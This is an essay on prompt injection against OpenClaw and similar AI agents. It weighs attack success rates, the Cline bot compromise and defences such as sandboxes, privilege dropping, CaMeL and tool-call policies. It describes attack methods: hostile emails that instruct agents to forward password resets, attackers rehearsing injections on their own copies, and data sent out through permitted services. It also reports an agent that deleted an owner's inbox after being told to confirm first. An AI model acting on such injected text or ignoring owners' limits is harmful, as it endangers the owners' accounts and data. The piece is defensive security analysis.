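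The calculation also assumes that the attempts were alike, but Irarrázaval says some were surprisingly sophisticated. If, for illustration, 60 of the 6,000 were as good as what a skilled attacker would send, those 60 failures would rule out only success rates above about 5 percent for skilled attacks. At a 5 percent success rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

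Skilled attackers can also practise where the victim can't see them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a proprietary assistant that helped developers deal with GitHub issues. The assistant gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the text in their own repository before trying a more valuable one. OpenClaw is even easier to practise on, because anyone can install it and pay for access to the same model. An attacker can't copy the victim's memory files or exact instructions, but may test a thousand versions of an email before sending the victim one that worked on their own installation.

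The formula can also err in the other direction. VentureBeat reported a 17.8 percent success rate for a single attempt against Opus 4.6 operating a screen. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, eight of them would raise the total to 79 percent, but in Anthropic's test it took 200. Presumably some of the attacks or tasks were easy and succeeded almost at once, while others failed many times, so repeated attempts helped the attacker much less than the formula predicts. Anyone who worked backwards from the 200-attempt figure would underestimate the success rate per attempt, getting 0.8 percent, less than a twentieth of the rate measured for a first try.

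A related problem arises when one attacker emails many people. At an average success rate of 0.05 percent, an email sent to 100,000 agents would work on about 50 of them. But if most of those agents run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to fail on the same emails, so one email may work on none of them and another on thousands. A careful attacker would look for the second kind, which the average doesn't show.

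For these reasons the 39 percent isn't a forecast. It is probably too high for someone who sends Fiu another 1,000 casual emails, because whatever made the first 6,000 fail would make most of those fail too. The challenge doesn't set a useful limit on the chance of success for someone who has practised on their own copy and sends a single email.

### How far a strong model settles the matter

Model quality arguably decides most of what happens to ordinary users. With the same software around them, one model blocked 39 of 47 hostile scenarios and another blocked eight. Thousands of people competed for a prize to extract one file from an agent that was able to email it to them, and none succeeded. Most hostile text on the internet is probably cruder than their attempts, because its writers aim at many targets instead of studying one. OpenClaw's maker was right to tell users to pick a strong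 model, and users who ignore that advice to save money take a much larger risk.

A low failure rate is not the same as a boundary. The parameterised query in the SQL example stops all attacks of that kind, not 99.95 percent of them, so an attacker gains nothing from preparation or a thousand more attempts. Preparation does help against a model. Khan's attack on his copy of Cline's bot worked every time on Opus 4.5. A model's average failure rate can be very low even when a particular attack works every time on its target, so a low average doesn't rule out such an attack.

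Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) also treats a low rate as insufficient. It divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

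If failures become five times rarer, as the coding figures for Mythos 5 suggest, but each one can do five times as much damage, the expected loss stays the same. Better resistance also encourages people to grant more access, which increases the possible damage. Someone who reads about Fiu can fairly decide to worry less about stray hostile emails, but connecting the agent to a bank account cancels the reduction in risk and may leave them with a larger expected loss than before.

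The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on what the agent can access. One failure in 2,000 would be excellent for a bot that can only label bug reports, because a person can correct a wrong label in seconds. But Cline's bot could access the credentials for publishing software to millions of developers, so an attacker needed to succeed only once.

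## Limits set outside the model

If an attacker needs to succeed only once, it makes sense to limit in advance the damage one success can do. The article's advice on this comes from James Wilson of *Risky Business*, who told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without isolating it, for example with a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules. These controls are deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's output, so they work even when the model fails to detect an attack.

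Wilson runs OpenClaw himself and wasn't telling people to stay away from it. In an episode of his Risky Business podcast, he is "joined" by one of his OpenClaw agents to discuss whether a language model could understand, modify or build a sophisticated set of iPhone exploits.

### What Wilson's measures stop

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system and disk, that runs inside a real one. If OpenClaw runs in a virtual machine and deletes everything it can find, it empties only the simulated disk, and the owner can replace the virtual machine. OpenClaw can't reach the laptop's photos, saved passwords and work documents unless the owner shares a folder. If a developer had kept Cline in a virtual machine in February, the copy of OpenClaw installed without permission would have been there instead of on the laptop.

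But the owner's mailbox is on the mail provider's servers, not the laptop, and the agent reaches it with a login that the owner has copied into the virtual machine. An injected instruction to forward password resets works just as well from inside the virtual machine. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, and her inbox would have been no safer if the machine had held nothing else.

An isolated network separates the agent's machine from other devices in a home or office, such as a backup drive or an internal server, so an intruder who takes over the agent can't easily use it to attack them. For most owners the isolation can't be complete, because the language model runs on a company's servers and OpenClaw has to reach it over the internet.

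A firewall allows or blocks connections based on their source and destination. A rule against incoming connections would have kept outsiders from reaching the control panels that Jamieson O'Reilly found. Rules for outgoing connections help more against prompt injection. If the machine can connect only to the model's provider, the mail provider and one chat service, an agent that tries to send the owner's passwords to an attacker's server will get an error.

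The attacker can instead ask for the passwords to be sent by email. Emails to the attacker and to the owner's mother both leave through an encrypted connection to the same mail server, so a firewall can't block one without blocking the other. Web browsing is even harder to restrict, because a list of permitted sites that is short enough to be safe leaves out most of the web, and attackers can have accounts on the permitted sites.

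Wilson's measures therefore protect nearly everything the owner hasn't given to the agent, which is a lot on an ordinary laptop. They do little to protect the accounts the agent is meant to use. Protecting those requires limits on particular actions.

### An agent with a stranger's privileges

The NCSC mostly recommends limits of this sort. David C wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do, and to rely less on keeping hostile text away from the model. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He also advises being suspicious of any vendor that claims its product can "stop" prompt injection.

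He recommends logging enough to notice an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed calls can be an early warning. But an attacker who practises on their own copy of OpenClaw leaves no failures in the victim's log, and few private owners will read their logs anyway. Logs are still useful after an attack for working out what happened, which Bargury did for Cline using only public records.

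David C also cites an "attractively simple" rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

A stranger who emails an OpenClaw owner can't read the owner's other mail, look at the calendar, write to people in the owner's name or delete anything. So the agent shouldn't be able to do those things either while the stranger's email is in its context.

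| Task involving the stranger's email | Does it survive the rule? |
|---|---|
| Summarise it for the owner | Yes, since the stranger could already tell the owner anything |
| Alert the owner on Telegram | Yes, if the software allows no other recipient |
| Draft a reply | Yes, if the draft draws only on this email and the owner sends it |
| Reply with a free slot from the calendar | No, unless the owner lets anyone see free slots |
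| Delete older messages that it mentions | No |
| Pay the attached invoice | No |

An agent can still do quite a lot under these limits. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives two everyday examples of what the agent is for, and the first fits easily within the limits. The agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends the owner a Telegram message about homework or upcoming activities. A hostile email could produce a false alert, perhaps with a bad link in it, but the owner already faced that risk by having an email address.

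The rule works much less well in the second example. The owner's brother sends a message asking which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find the answer and reply. The brother has no right to search the owner's mail, so an agent that has read his message can't search it either. The owner could avoid this by typing the question out, but the agent would then have to open the receipt. A shop wrote the receipt, and the shop has no right to send messages to the brother, so the agent couldn't send him the answer. Read strictly, the rule prevents almost any task in which an agent looks something up in a mailbox and then acts on it, because other people wrote most of the mail.

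It also isn't obvious when the agent should get its privileges back. The stranger's email stays in the context after the agent has handled it, so the safe choice is to wait until a new session starts. Any note the agent saves before then would also have to keep the stranger's low privileges. Dividing the work between two models is less clumsy than using one, because the model that reads strangers' text then never needs any privileges.

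### Making the plan before reading the mail

David C refers his readers to two papers from 2025 that develop this idea. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, present a system called CaMeL. Suppose the owner types a request to find out which iPad they bought for their father and send the answer to their brother. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

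1. A first model, which has seen only the owner's request, writes a short program. The program searches the mail for the receipt, extracts the product's name, looks up the brother in the owner's contacts and sends him the name.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the product's name, the interpreter passes the emails to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value of the kind requested. The first model sees neither the emails nor the value.
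4. The interpreter keeps a record with every value of where it came from and who may read it. The product's name inherits its record from the receipt, and the brother's address inherits its record from the contacts.
5. Before a tool call that could do harm, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might require that the recipient come from the owner's own contacts and be allowed to read the message. If the check fails, the interpreter asks the owner.

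If the search also finds a hostile email with an instruction to forward password resets, the instruction may completely fool the second model. But the program has no line that fetches password resets, and the second model's output cannot add one.

This is remarkably close to the parameterised query. The program is fixed first, with places for the data, and the data arrives later and can only fill those places. David C had argued that Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy doesn't carry over to language models, which produce a tool call from everything in their context at once. CaMeL gets around this by having the interpreter assemble the call. The recipient and the message are then separate values again, and software can attach permissions to each. (Debenedetti and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, after the older idea.)

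The values themselves can still be false. An attacker who sends a fake receipt might get the agent to tell the brother about the wrong iPad, or to send him a scam in place of the product's name. Some information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads a web page only when a private email contains a certain word, whoever runs the page learns something about the email. CaMeL has a stricter mode that closes some of these leaks, but it interrupts the owner more often.

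Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used a little under three times as many tokens, and someone has to write its policies.

That is a small loss for such a strong guarantee, but it would probably be larger for OpenClaw. AgentDojo has few tasks in which the agent must read something before it knows what to do next. CaMeL can't, by design, carry out a request to do whatever a certain email says, because the first model has to write the program without seeing the email. Installing software by following its README fails for the same reason. Many of the tasks that Li, Wen and colleagues wrote for *AgentDyn* would also fail, since each depends on a helpful instruction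 in someone else's text.

The other paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to build an agent. All follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They differ mainly in how much freedom the model keeps.

The tightest limit is the action selector, in which the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Cline's bot could have worked roughly this way, with the model able only to choose a label for each bug report. It would sometimes choose the wrong label, but it could do no other harm. Plan-then-execute allows the model more freedom. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, so a hostile calendar entry can change what a message to the boss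 says but not who receives it.

Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate model reads each one and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no, and other software combines the answers. This would work well for the school emails, because a hostile message could corrupt only the answer about itself. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a model with tools directs a model without them and handles its answers only as variables whose contents it cannot read. CaMeL extends this into the code-then-execute pattern, in which the first model writes a whole program. The last pattern, context minimisation, removes text from the context once it is no longer needed. For example, after a customer's question is turned into a database query, the software could delete the question before the model writes its reply.

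Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten sample applications and discuss how much each pattern would reduce usefulness, but they don't give scores. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. OpenClaw's appeal is that it's a general-purpose agent, so its owners would have to apply the patterns one task at a time.

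In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the setting in which Anthropic's own tests found Opus 4.6 most vulnerable. Such agents normally look at the screen before every step, but here a planner writes out the whole task in advance, with branches for what might appear. Agents using this design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add steps, but they could change what was on the screen so that the agent took a legitimate branch at the wrong moment. ZoneClaw, the memory system that Ma and colleagues tested on OpenClaw, takes a similar approach.

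### Checking each tool call

CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent. It takes less work to leave the agent unchanged and check each tool call before it runs. Josh Devon's team at the company Sondera has released a research extension that does this for OpenClaw, which he described in a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article. The extension compares each call with written policies and denies any call that violates them, however the model arrived at it.

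Devon used Yue's inbox as his example. He wrote that an agent will treat a request such as "confirm before acting" as a suggestion if deleting the inbox looks like the most efficient way to its goal. Yue's own explanation was that the instruction had dropped out of the context. In either case, a policy would have helped, such as one that holds every call to delete mail until the owner presses a button. Compaction can't remove this rule because it was never in the context, and the model can't choose to ignore it.

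Such a rule depends on how well it describes the action. Deleting a message is easy to recognise when the agent has to use a separate tool named "delete message", but much harder when it can run any command, because many different commands can delete mail. OpenClaw's own command checks failed repeatedly for this reason. Wilson thinks the trend is in the wrong direction. In "MCP is Dead", a solo episode of Risky Business, he argues that models tend to use the shell (the computer's command line) directly rather than the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving them separate tools, and that this will have serious consequences for security.

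An owner who wants dependable policies should therefore withhold the shell where possible and offer a few narrow tools instead. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from May 2026, an owner can deny a tool to one agent or to all of them, and turning on the sandbox doesn't restore it.

Another weakness of policies that ask the owner for approval is that people who are asked too often stop reading the question. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code partly to reduce the number of these questions. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user defines which files and network addresses shell commands may touch, and the operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program it starts. Claude can then run most commands without asking. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's file-editing tools and any outside services the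 user has connected need their own rules.

### Whether a contained agent is still worth having

Krebs wrote that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, and some of his readers concluded that isolating it defeats the purpose. They have a point, since people install a personal assistant to help with personal matters. Anthropic says that the wider access it now gives Claude has made its developers more productive, so the gains are real.

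*The Clawbot/Moltbot/Openclaw Problem*, by the security company Oso, observes that people skip isolation because it is inconvenient, and adds that "Inconvenience is the point." This won't persuade someone who installed OpenClaw for convenience, and owners tend to switch off controls that annoy them. Oso's practical advice is better. The company suggests starting with every tool denied, adding tools one at a time, and making each one read-only by default. It also suggests that anyone tempted to grant write access imagine explaining the decision to their boss or partner.

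1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, much as a company would do for a new employee. An agent set up this way can't access the owner's mailbox, but it can see whatever the owner forwards or shares, and anything it sends comes from its own address.

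The comparison with a new employee is a good one, because few managers would give a new assistant the password to their own email. The school alerts would work almost as well as before if a mail rule forwarded messages from the school. The agent could answer the question about the iPad only if the owner had thought to forward the receipt. An attacker who controlled this agent could still steal everything the owner had shared with it, but not ten years of old mail.

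OpenClaw's announcement says of the school example that one inbox, a few things to look for and one place to send the result are "already enough to be useful". The objection therefore seems right about the most ambitious uses but wrong about many ordinary ones. But the announcement also invites people to start with one workflow and let it grow across more of their life and work. Limits that suited the first task will get in the way of later ones, and the owner will have to change the task or loosen the limits.

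Companies can use more layers of protection than a private owner can. OpenAI says it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with trusted control services, a sandbox, automatic review, separate identities for the agents, and monitoring. Although OpenAI makes some of the strongest models available, it evidently doesn't rely on the models alone to keep these agents safe.

### What OpenClaw does by default

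OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. According to TechSpot, the release, formally numbered 2026.8.1, is the largest update since the agent's launch, with more than 16,000 merged contributions, roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. The team set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but ended up reworking most of the program, including its security.

The sandbox OpenClaw already had is stricter than its reputation suggests. According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands in the standard version have no network connection and can't read the host's environment variables, where people often keep passwords and keys. By default, they also can't access the agent's normal working folder. But the Gateway, which handles the chat apps, runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox presumably does little to stop an agent from messaging the wrong person. Owners can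 also set tools to run outside it.

According to the same page, sandboxing was off by default in May, and version 2.0 doesn't seem to have changed that. Parvez Mohammed of Techlatest.net installed a later version, 2026.9.3, on a Mac. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), an AI-written summary of his first test, reports that the default setting was labelled "Full Access" and let the agent run commands on the host without approval. In a second test, summarised in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), OpenClaw's own security check flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical issue. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its working folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. That inconsistency suggests the refusal came from a small model's judgement rather than a technical barrier. These results come from one person's installations,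 but the sandbox warning is significant because it came from OpenClaw itself.

Turning the sandbox on doesn't remove every risk, because the sandbox is also software and can have flaws of its own. *CVE-2026-28468*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one in OpenClaw versions from late January to mid-February 2026. The component that controlled the sandboxed browser accepted requests without checking who sent them, so an attacker already on the machine could take over the browser.

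The security company Trail of Bits has since audited OpenClaw and found more flaws. The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, in which its engineers work with the maintainers of open-source projects and use OpenAI's models to search for bugs (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), summarising OpenClaw's own account from September, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. The developers have fixed all those that could be acted on, and the fixes are in version 2.0 and a long-term support release.

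That is a respectable result for a program that had received 470 security advisories in eleven weeks earlier in the year. But such an audit mainly finds places where software fails to enforce its own rules. If an agent deletes files on a machine whose owner never turned on the sandbox, it hasn't broken any rule, so the deletion wouldn't add to the count of 24.

Several of the flaws arose because permissions sometimes failed to carry over when one request led to several steps, or because the software checked one resource and then acted on another, or let a long-running task keep access that the owner had since revoked. These causes matter for the designs above, because a rule that lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text depends on software tracking permissions through each step, applying them to the right resource, and noticing when they are revoked. The documentation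 for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released in the autumn, now has pages on "The trust boundary" and "Policy as code", so the developers appear to be working in this direction.

Other projects chose different defaults. Li and colleagues point out in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that an agent's risk depends both on the model and on how the surrounding software grants authority and isolates execution, which varies widely among similar agents. NanoClaw, a much smaller open-source agent from early 2026, runs its agents in containers (a lighter relative of the virtual machine) by default. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell, which is also an option in OpenClaw's own settings. Someone who installs either and keeps the defaults gets much of the protection that Wilson recommended for the laptop, but if they connect their main mailbox, they still have to decide what the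 agent may do with it.

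## How security practitioners reacted in March 2026

Security people in March 2026 also argued mainly about how much power to give an agent. Krebs's readers discussed it in the comments under his article and in a thread that started the next day on Slashdot, a technology news and discussion site. They were a self-selected group and most used pseudonyms, so this section considers their arguments without counting how many people held each view. Meanwhile, security professionals, journalists and officials reacted to OpenClaw itself and to the attack on Cline, mostly without mentioning Krebs.

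### Readers on data and code

Hardly anyone commenting under the article discussed its phrase about data and code. Readers discussed it more under Slashdot's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts*, where they also made the telephone comparison. One thought another kind of AI might eventually keep data and control separate, but that language models never would because they treat everything as language.

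A better discussion had started on March 5 on LWN, a Linux news site, where readers responded to grith's account of the Cline attack. One reader expected someone to invent a model that cleanly separates instructions from data, just as someone had invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. Another doubted that anyone was interested in a completely different design when they could use more processors instead.

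A third LWN reader, excors, argued that the danger comes from the software that acts on the model's output, not from the model, which only turns text into other text. Putting the same software around `echo`, a command that repeats its input, would cause the same trouble, in excors's view. The comparison goes a little too far, since `echo` would pass on every attack and a good model refuses most of them. But it explains why a builder can make an agent safer without improving the model.

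According to excors, the builder can either constrain what the model outputs or remove the software's ability to do harm. The first seemed impossible to excors, who said nobody wanted the second because the money is in agents that work without supervision. Another reader pointed out that the output can be constrained to an extent. When a developer asks some OpenAI models for JSON, a structured data format, the system permits only tokens that could continue a valid JSON response. This can guarantee that a request to send an email is correctly formed, but not that the email goes to the right person, unless the format lists the permitted recipients.

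### Giving agents no authority

A commenter called mark asked on Krebs on Security how OpenClaw differs from an intruder with full control of your computer, other than that you download it yourself. One difference is that OpenClaw normally works for its owner, but there is a serious argument behind the question. If strangers can get a program to follow their instructions, they may be able to do anything the program can do, and the owner can't know in advance who will succeed. David C's advice to builders is based on much the same reasoning.

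One Slashdot reader compared AI systems to lying teenagers, whom nobody would trust with the title to their house or the passwords to their bank accounts. The reader would let an AI send its user's messages and do nothing else. An agent with only this permission can still leak whatever it has read, because sending messages is one of the three conditions in Willison's trifecta.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist and security expert at New York University, had given another reason for caution a month before the article. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story from early February, he said of AI agents, "we don't understand why they do what they do". He said the security community struggles to keep up because AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features. He compared giving agents access to a computer to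 giving a toddler a butcher knife. Cappos works on making the technology safe to use and wasn't calling for a ban. But if he's right about the pace, people will keep granting agents new powers before anyone has had time to study them.

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied in the same story that the security work was "simply not done yet". He said the main breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, and that he meant the project for technically skilled people who understand the risks. But the story opens with Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw sent him and his wife more than 500 messages after he gave it access to iMessage. Summer Yue, who directs AI safety work at Meta, lost control of her inbox later that month. If people like these can't tell when the software is about to misbehave, technical skill is not much protection.

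Jamieson O'Reilly's remark that adoption of AI agents is inevitable is the usual answer to people who would rather not use them. A commenter called Impossibly Stupid compared it to announcing that we will drive off a cliff and asking only how to survive. O'Reilly was predicting what organisations will do, and even a correct prediction doesn't give any one of them a reason to adopt agents. A better answer is that agents differ in how much damage they can do. Refusing to grant any authority makes sense for an agent with full access to a laptop and a mailbox, but it would also rule out a bot that can only label bug reports.

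### Isolation, and what it leaves out

Microsoft published the strictest case for isolation, *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), on February 19. It advises organisations that must evaluate OpenClaw to run it only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, to give the agent its own login with few privileges and access only to non-sensitive data, and to plan on rebuilding the machine. Kaspersky, which sells security software, advises hobbyists in *Don’t get pinched* to use a spare computer or a rented server and never a work machine. In March, Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on similar advice in *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, and also suggested turning off automatic updates for add-ons, since a compromised update could bring in malicious code.

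On Slashdot, a reader agreed that heavily isolated sandboxes were the only known fix but added that they "kind of" defeat the purpose of such agents. Impossibly Stupid argued that even a small amount of security would break the illusion of higher productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) had reported a researcher, Shea-Blymyer, as noting that OpenClaw decides for itself when to use its skills and how to combine them. Its developers can fix individual vulnerabilities, but they can't easily remove the risk that comes with this independence, because the independence is also what attracts people to the program.

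The strength of the objection depends on what the isolation covers. The measures James Wilson recommended to Krebs protect the rest of the laptop but still let the agent into the owner's mailbox, so the agent remains mostly useful. Microsoft's advice also rules out access to the mailbox, because almost everyone's mail is sensitive. An agent set up this way is good for learning about agents but can't do much of a personal assistant's work.

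O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, takes a position between the two. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he says he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business. (A CISO is a company's chief information security officer.) He is comfortable with experiments in which the agent has its own machine, credentials, email address and chat account, and its owner shares information with it only on a need-to-know basis. He also says that no way of using OpenClaw is free of risk.

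### Blaming cheap models

Colin, another commenter on the article, uses coding agents and has seen them behave well. He suspected that people run OpenClaw on very cheap models, which make far more mistakes than a model like Claude Opus. The comparison of six models on the same OpenClaw software suggests he was at least partly right. Kaspersky similarly recommended Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model at the time for spotting prompt injections.

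A commenter called Mike replied that not everyone can afford to run a top model constantly. Irarrázaval's email challenge gives a rough idea of the cost. He spent more than $500 on about 6,000 emails, or a little over eight cents each. At that rate, an owner who gets 100 emails a day would pay about $250 a month just to have them read, which is a strong incentive to pick a cheaper model.

Security measures can also compete for the same budget and hardware. One Slashdot reader planned to run an agent in a container on a small computer, with a very light language model. This setup would protect the reader's other files and keep the text off a model company's servers. But such a small model is probably easier to fool, so the agent may be less safe with whatever the reader connects to it.

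Cheap models can't explain the attack on Cline, though, since the model Khan fooled in his tests was Opus 4.5, the one Kaspersky recommended.

### Controls the model can't override

Richard Steven Hack, commenting under the article, argued that nobody can make AI secure from within because it is inherently probabilistic. He argued that no amount of instructions to the model would help, and proposed imposing deterministic systems on top. Another reader objected that this is true of language models but not of all AI, though they agreed that useful agents will need many more deterministic tools.

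Hack's conclusion is sound, but the main problem is that nobody can list in advance the texts that will fool a model. Chance matters less. A developer can remove most of the randomness by setting the model to choose the most likely token every time, but an attacker could still fool it, and a text that worked once would then work more reliably. A rule that forbids emails to unknown addresses applies no matter which text fooled the model.

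Josh Devon made the same case in his comment about Yue's inbox and linked to a tool from his company, Sondera. Sondera gives away the policy engine and the connections to OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor (another coding agent), but it still benefits if people decide they need such controls. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, since anyone can build a check of this kind.

Willison's March 6 note on the Cline attack, written two days before the article, also fits this position. He assumes that a stranger could trick the bot and spends most of the note on what the bot could reach. He also faults Cline for not promptly handling Khan's report, and is thankful that the attacker did nothing worse than install OpenClaw. The case supports setting limits outside the model, but one forgotten connection, such as the shared cache here, can undo them.

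VentureBeat offered a more general reply to people who would add controls. Six independent teams had released six defences for OpenClaw within 14 days, and by its analysis three weaknesses survived all of them:

- An agent can send private data out through a permitted service, using its own valid login, so that monitoring tools record normal activity.
- Agents or skills that share a context can pass a planted instruction to one another.
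- Agents that delegate work to other agents don't verify who they are dealing with.

The first weakness is a problem for tools that look for suspicious programs or altered files. It is much less of a problem for a rule about recipients, which would block an email to a stranger however normal the email looked. VentureBeat itself recommends requiring a person's approval before the agent sends data to an outside address. Another of the six defences, IronClaw, attaches passwords to requests only as they leave its sandbox, so the code running inside has no access to the passwords. An attacker then can't get a tool to reveal a password but may still get the agent to use it.

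O'Reilly considered the shared context the hardest of the three to fix because it is closely tied to prompt injection. He told VentureBeat that isolation and checks while the agent runs could help, but that closing the gap would take deep changes to how agents handle memory and prompts from several sources. He had also proposed a standard under which every skill would declare its capabilities before running, much as a phone app asks for access to the camera. Powell, a security specialist at the IT services company CDW, told Infosecurity Magazine that such a standard could help but would be harder to enforce than on phones, where Apple and Google control the platforms. OpenClaw has no such owner, and anyone can share a skill outside ClawHub.

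### Adopting agents with rules

Companies were already banning OpenClaw. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026), published on March 20, lists bans by Meta and the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot Market. But every expert Infosecurity Magazine consulted generally opposed outright bans. Fernando Tucci of Trend Micro's AI security business called a blanket ban "lazy" and said it would push the problem into shadow IT, meaning software employees use without their IT department's approval. In the same article, he described OpenClaw as an automated backdoor. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, conceded that a ban might suit some organisations, particularly in highly regulated industries.

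Kelley supported her view with a report by the security company Permiso that 22 percent of monitored organisations had employees running OpenClaw without authorisation. VentureBeat attributes the same percentage to another company, Token Security, which was describing its enterprise customers. Either way, the figure is a good reason to search for OpenClaw on company machines, but it doesn't show whether those organisations had banned it. Testing whether bans lead employees to hide their use would require comparing companies that banned OpenClaw with companies that didn't, and none of these experts cited such a comparison.

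A ban might work fairly well on computers that a company manages. Adversa AI notes that security vendors quickly released ways to detect OpenClaw across a company and remove it with one click. The case against bans is stronger for employees' own devices, which the company can't search. VentureBeat cites Kaspersky's warning that an agent on a personal device can also endanger an employer, because people keep work logins there.

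Adversa AI also argues that companies that ban agents will fall behind. Its example is a software startup whose OpenClaw agent reportedly books three to five sales meetings a week for about $25 a month in model fees. That would be a bargain, but it's one company's report about one agent, and it doesn't account for the harm a mistake could cause.

Nearly everyone making this argument sells something that companies need only if they adopt agents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Adversa AI sells simulated attacks on agents and recommends its own products in the article. Noma Security and Trend Micro sell protection for AI systems, CDW sells IT services, and O'Reilly runs a security testing firm and advises OpenClaw. These interests don't make them wrong, and in April Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* also argued for engaging with the technology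 under agreed guardrails.

Their practical advice is also much closer to a ban than the argument suggests. Infosecurity Magazine advises security chiefs first to install security updates and then to treat OpenClaw "like radioactive material". It recommends running the agent in a sandbox with no production data or company credentials, and having a person approve every command before it runs. It also suggests using separate agents for research and automation, so that the two don't share privileges, and reading the source of every skill before installing it. An employee who followed this advice couldn't connect OpenClaw to the company's email or files, and a ban would probably be meant to stop those same uses.

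### China's restrictions

Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report of March 11. Some of these organizations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval.

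Bloomberg attributed these details to unnamed people, and the two authorities it asked for comment did not immediately reply. Parashuraman (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Adversa AI later wrote that China's technology ministry had barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, a simpler and stronger claim than Bloomberg's. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes public risk alerts in which regulators required companies to restrict access to sensitive data and keep audit logs. The regulators also prohibited unprotected use in finance and other key industries, which leaves room for protected use.

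Local governments were promoting OpenClaw at the same time. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies building on it, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions that thousands attended a February training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Adversa AI took the split as a sign that even the government was conflicted. That may be right, since different officials were responsible, but a government can consistently let startups experiment with software while keeping it out of a state bank, where one successful attack could do far more damage. Kelley had made much the same exception for regulated industries.

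### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was cautious about OpenClaw when he spoke at an investor conference on March 4, four days before Krebs published. Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026) quotes him as saying he couldn't launch it at Microsoft because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus". He also called it "a fantastic innovation", and some of his staff were already building on it. According to GeekWire, Omar Shahine, a corporate vice president, had shown colleagues his own OpenClaw assistant on February 26. By May 1, more than 3,000 people inside Microsoft were using ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, every day.

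On June 2 Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, a personal agent for work built on OpenClaw, for customers in its early-access programme. Microsoft had clearly rejected the view that nobody should use such agents, but it did adopt the isolation and outside controls that others had wanted. It treats the container in which Scout's agent runs as untrusted, and keeps the agent's identity, access tokens and policies outside it. Barry, in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*, quotes an unflattering explanation from Zbyněk Sopuch of Safetica, which sells data security: "competitive pressure will almost always win in the end". By late October Microsoft was also offering companies a way to find the agents running on their own computers. Microsoft wrote in *Now generally available* that these agents had moved "from experimentation into everyday work".
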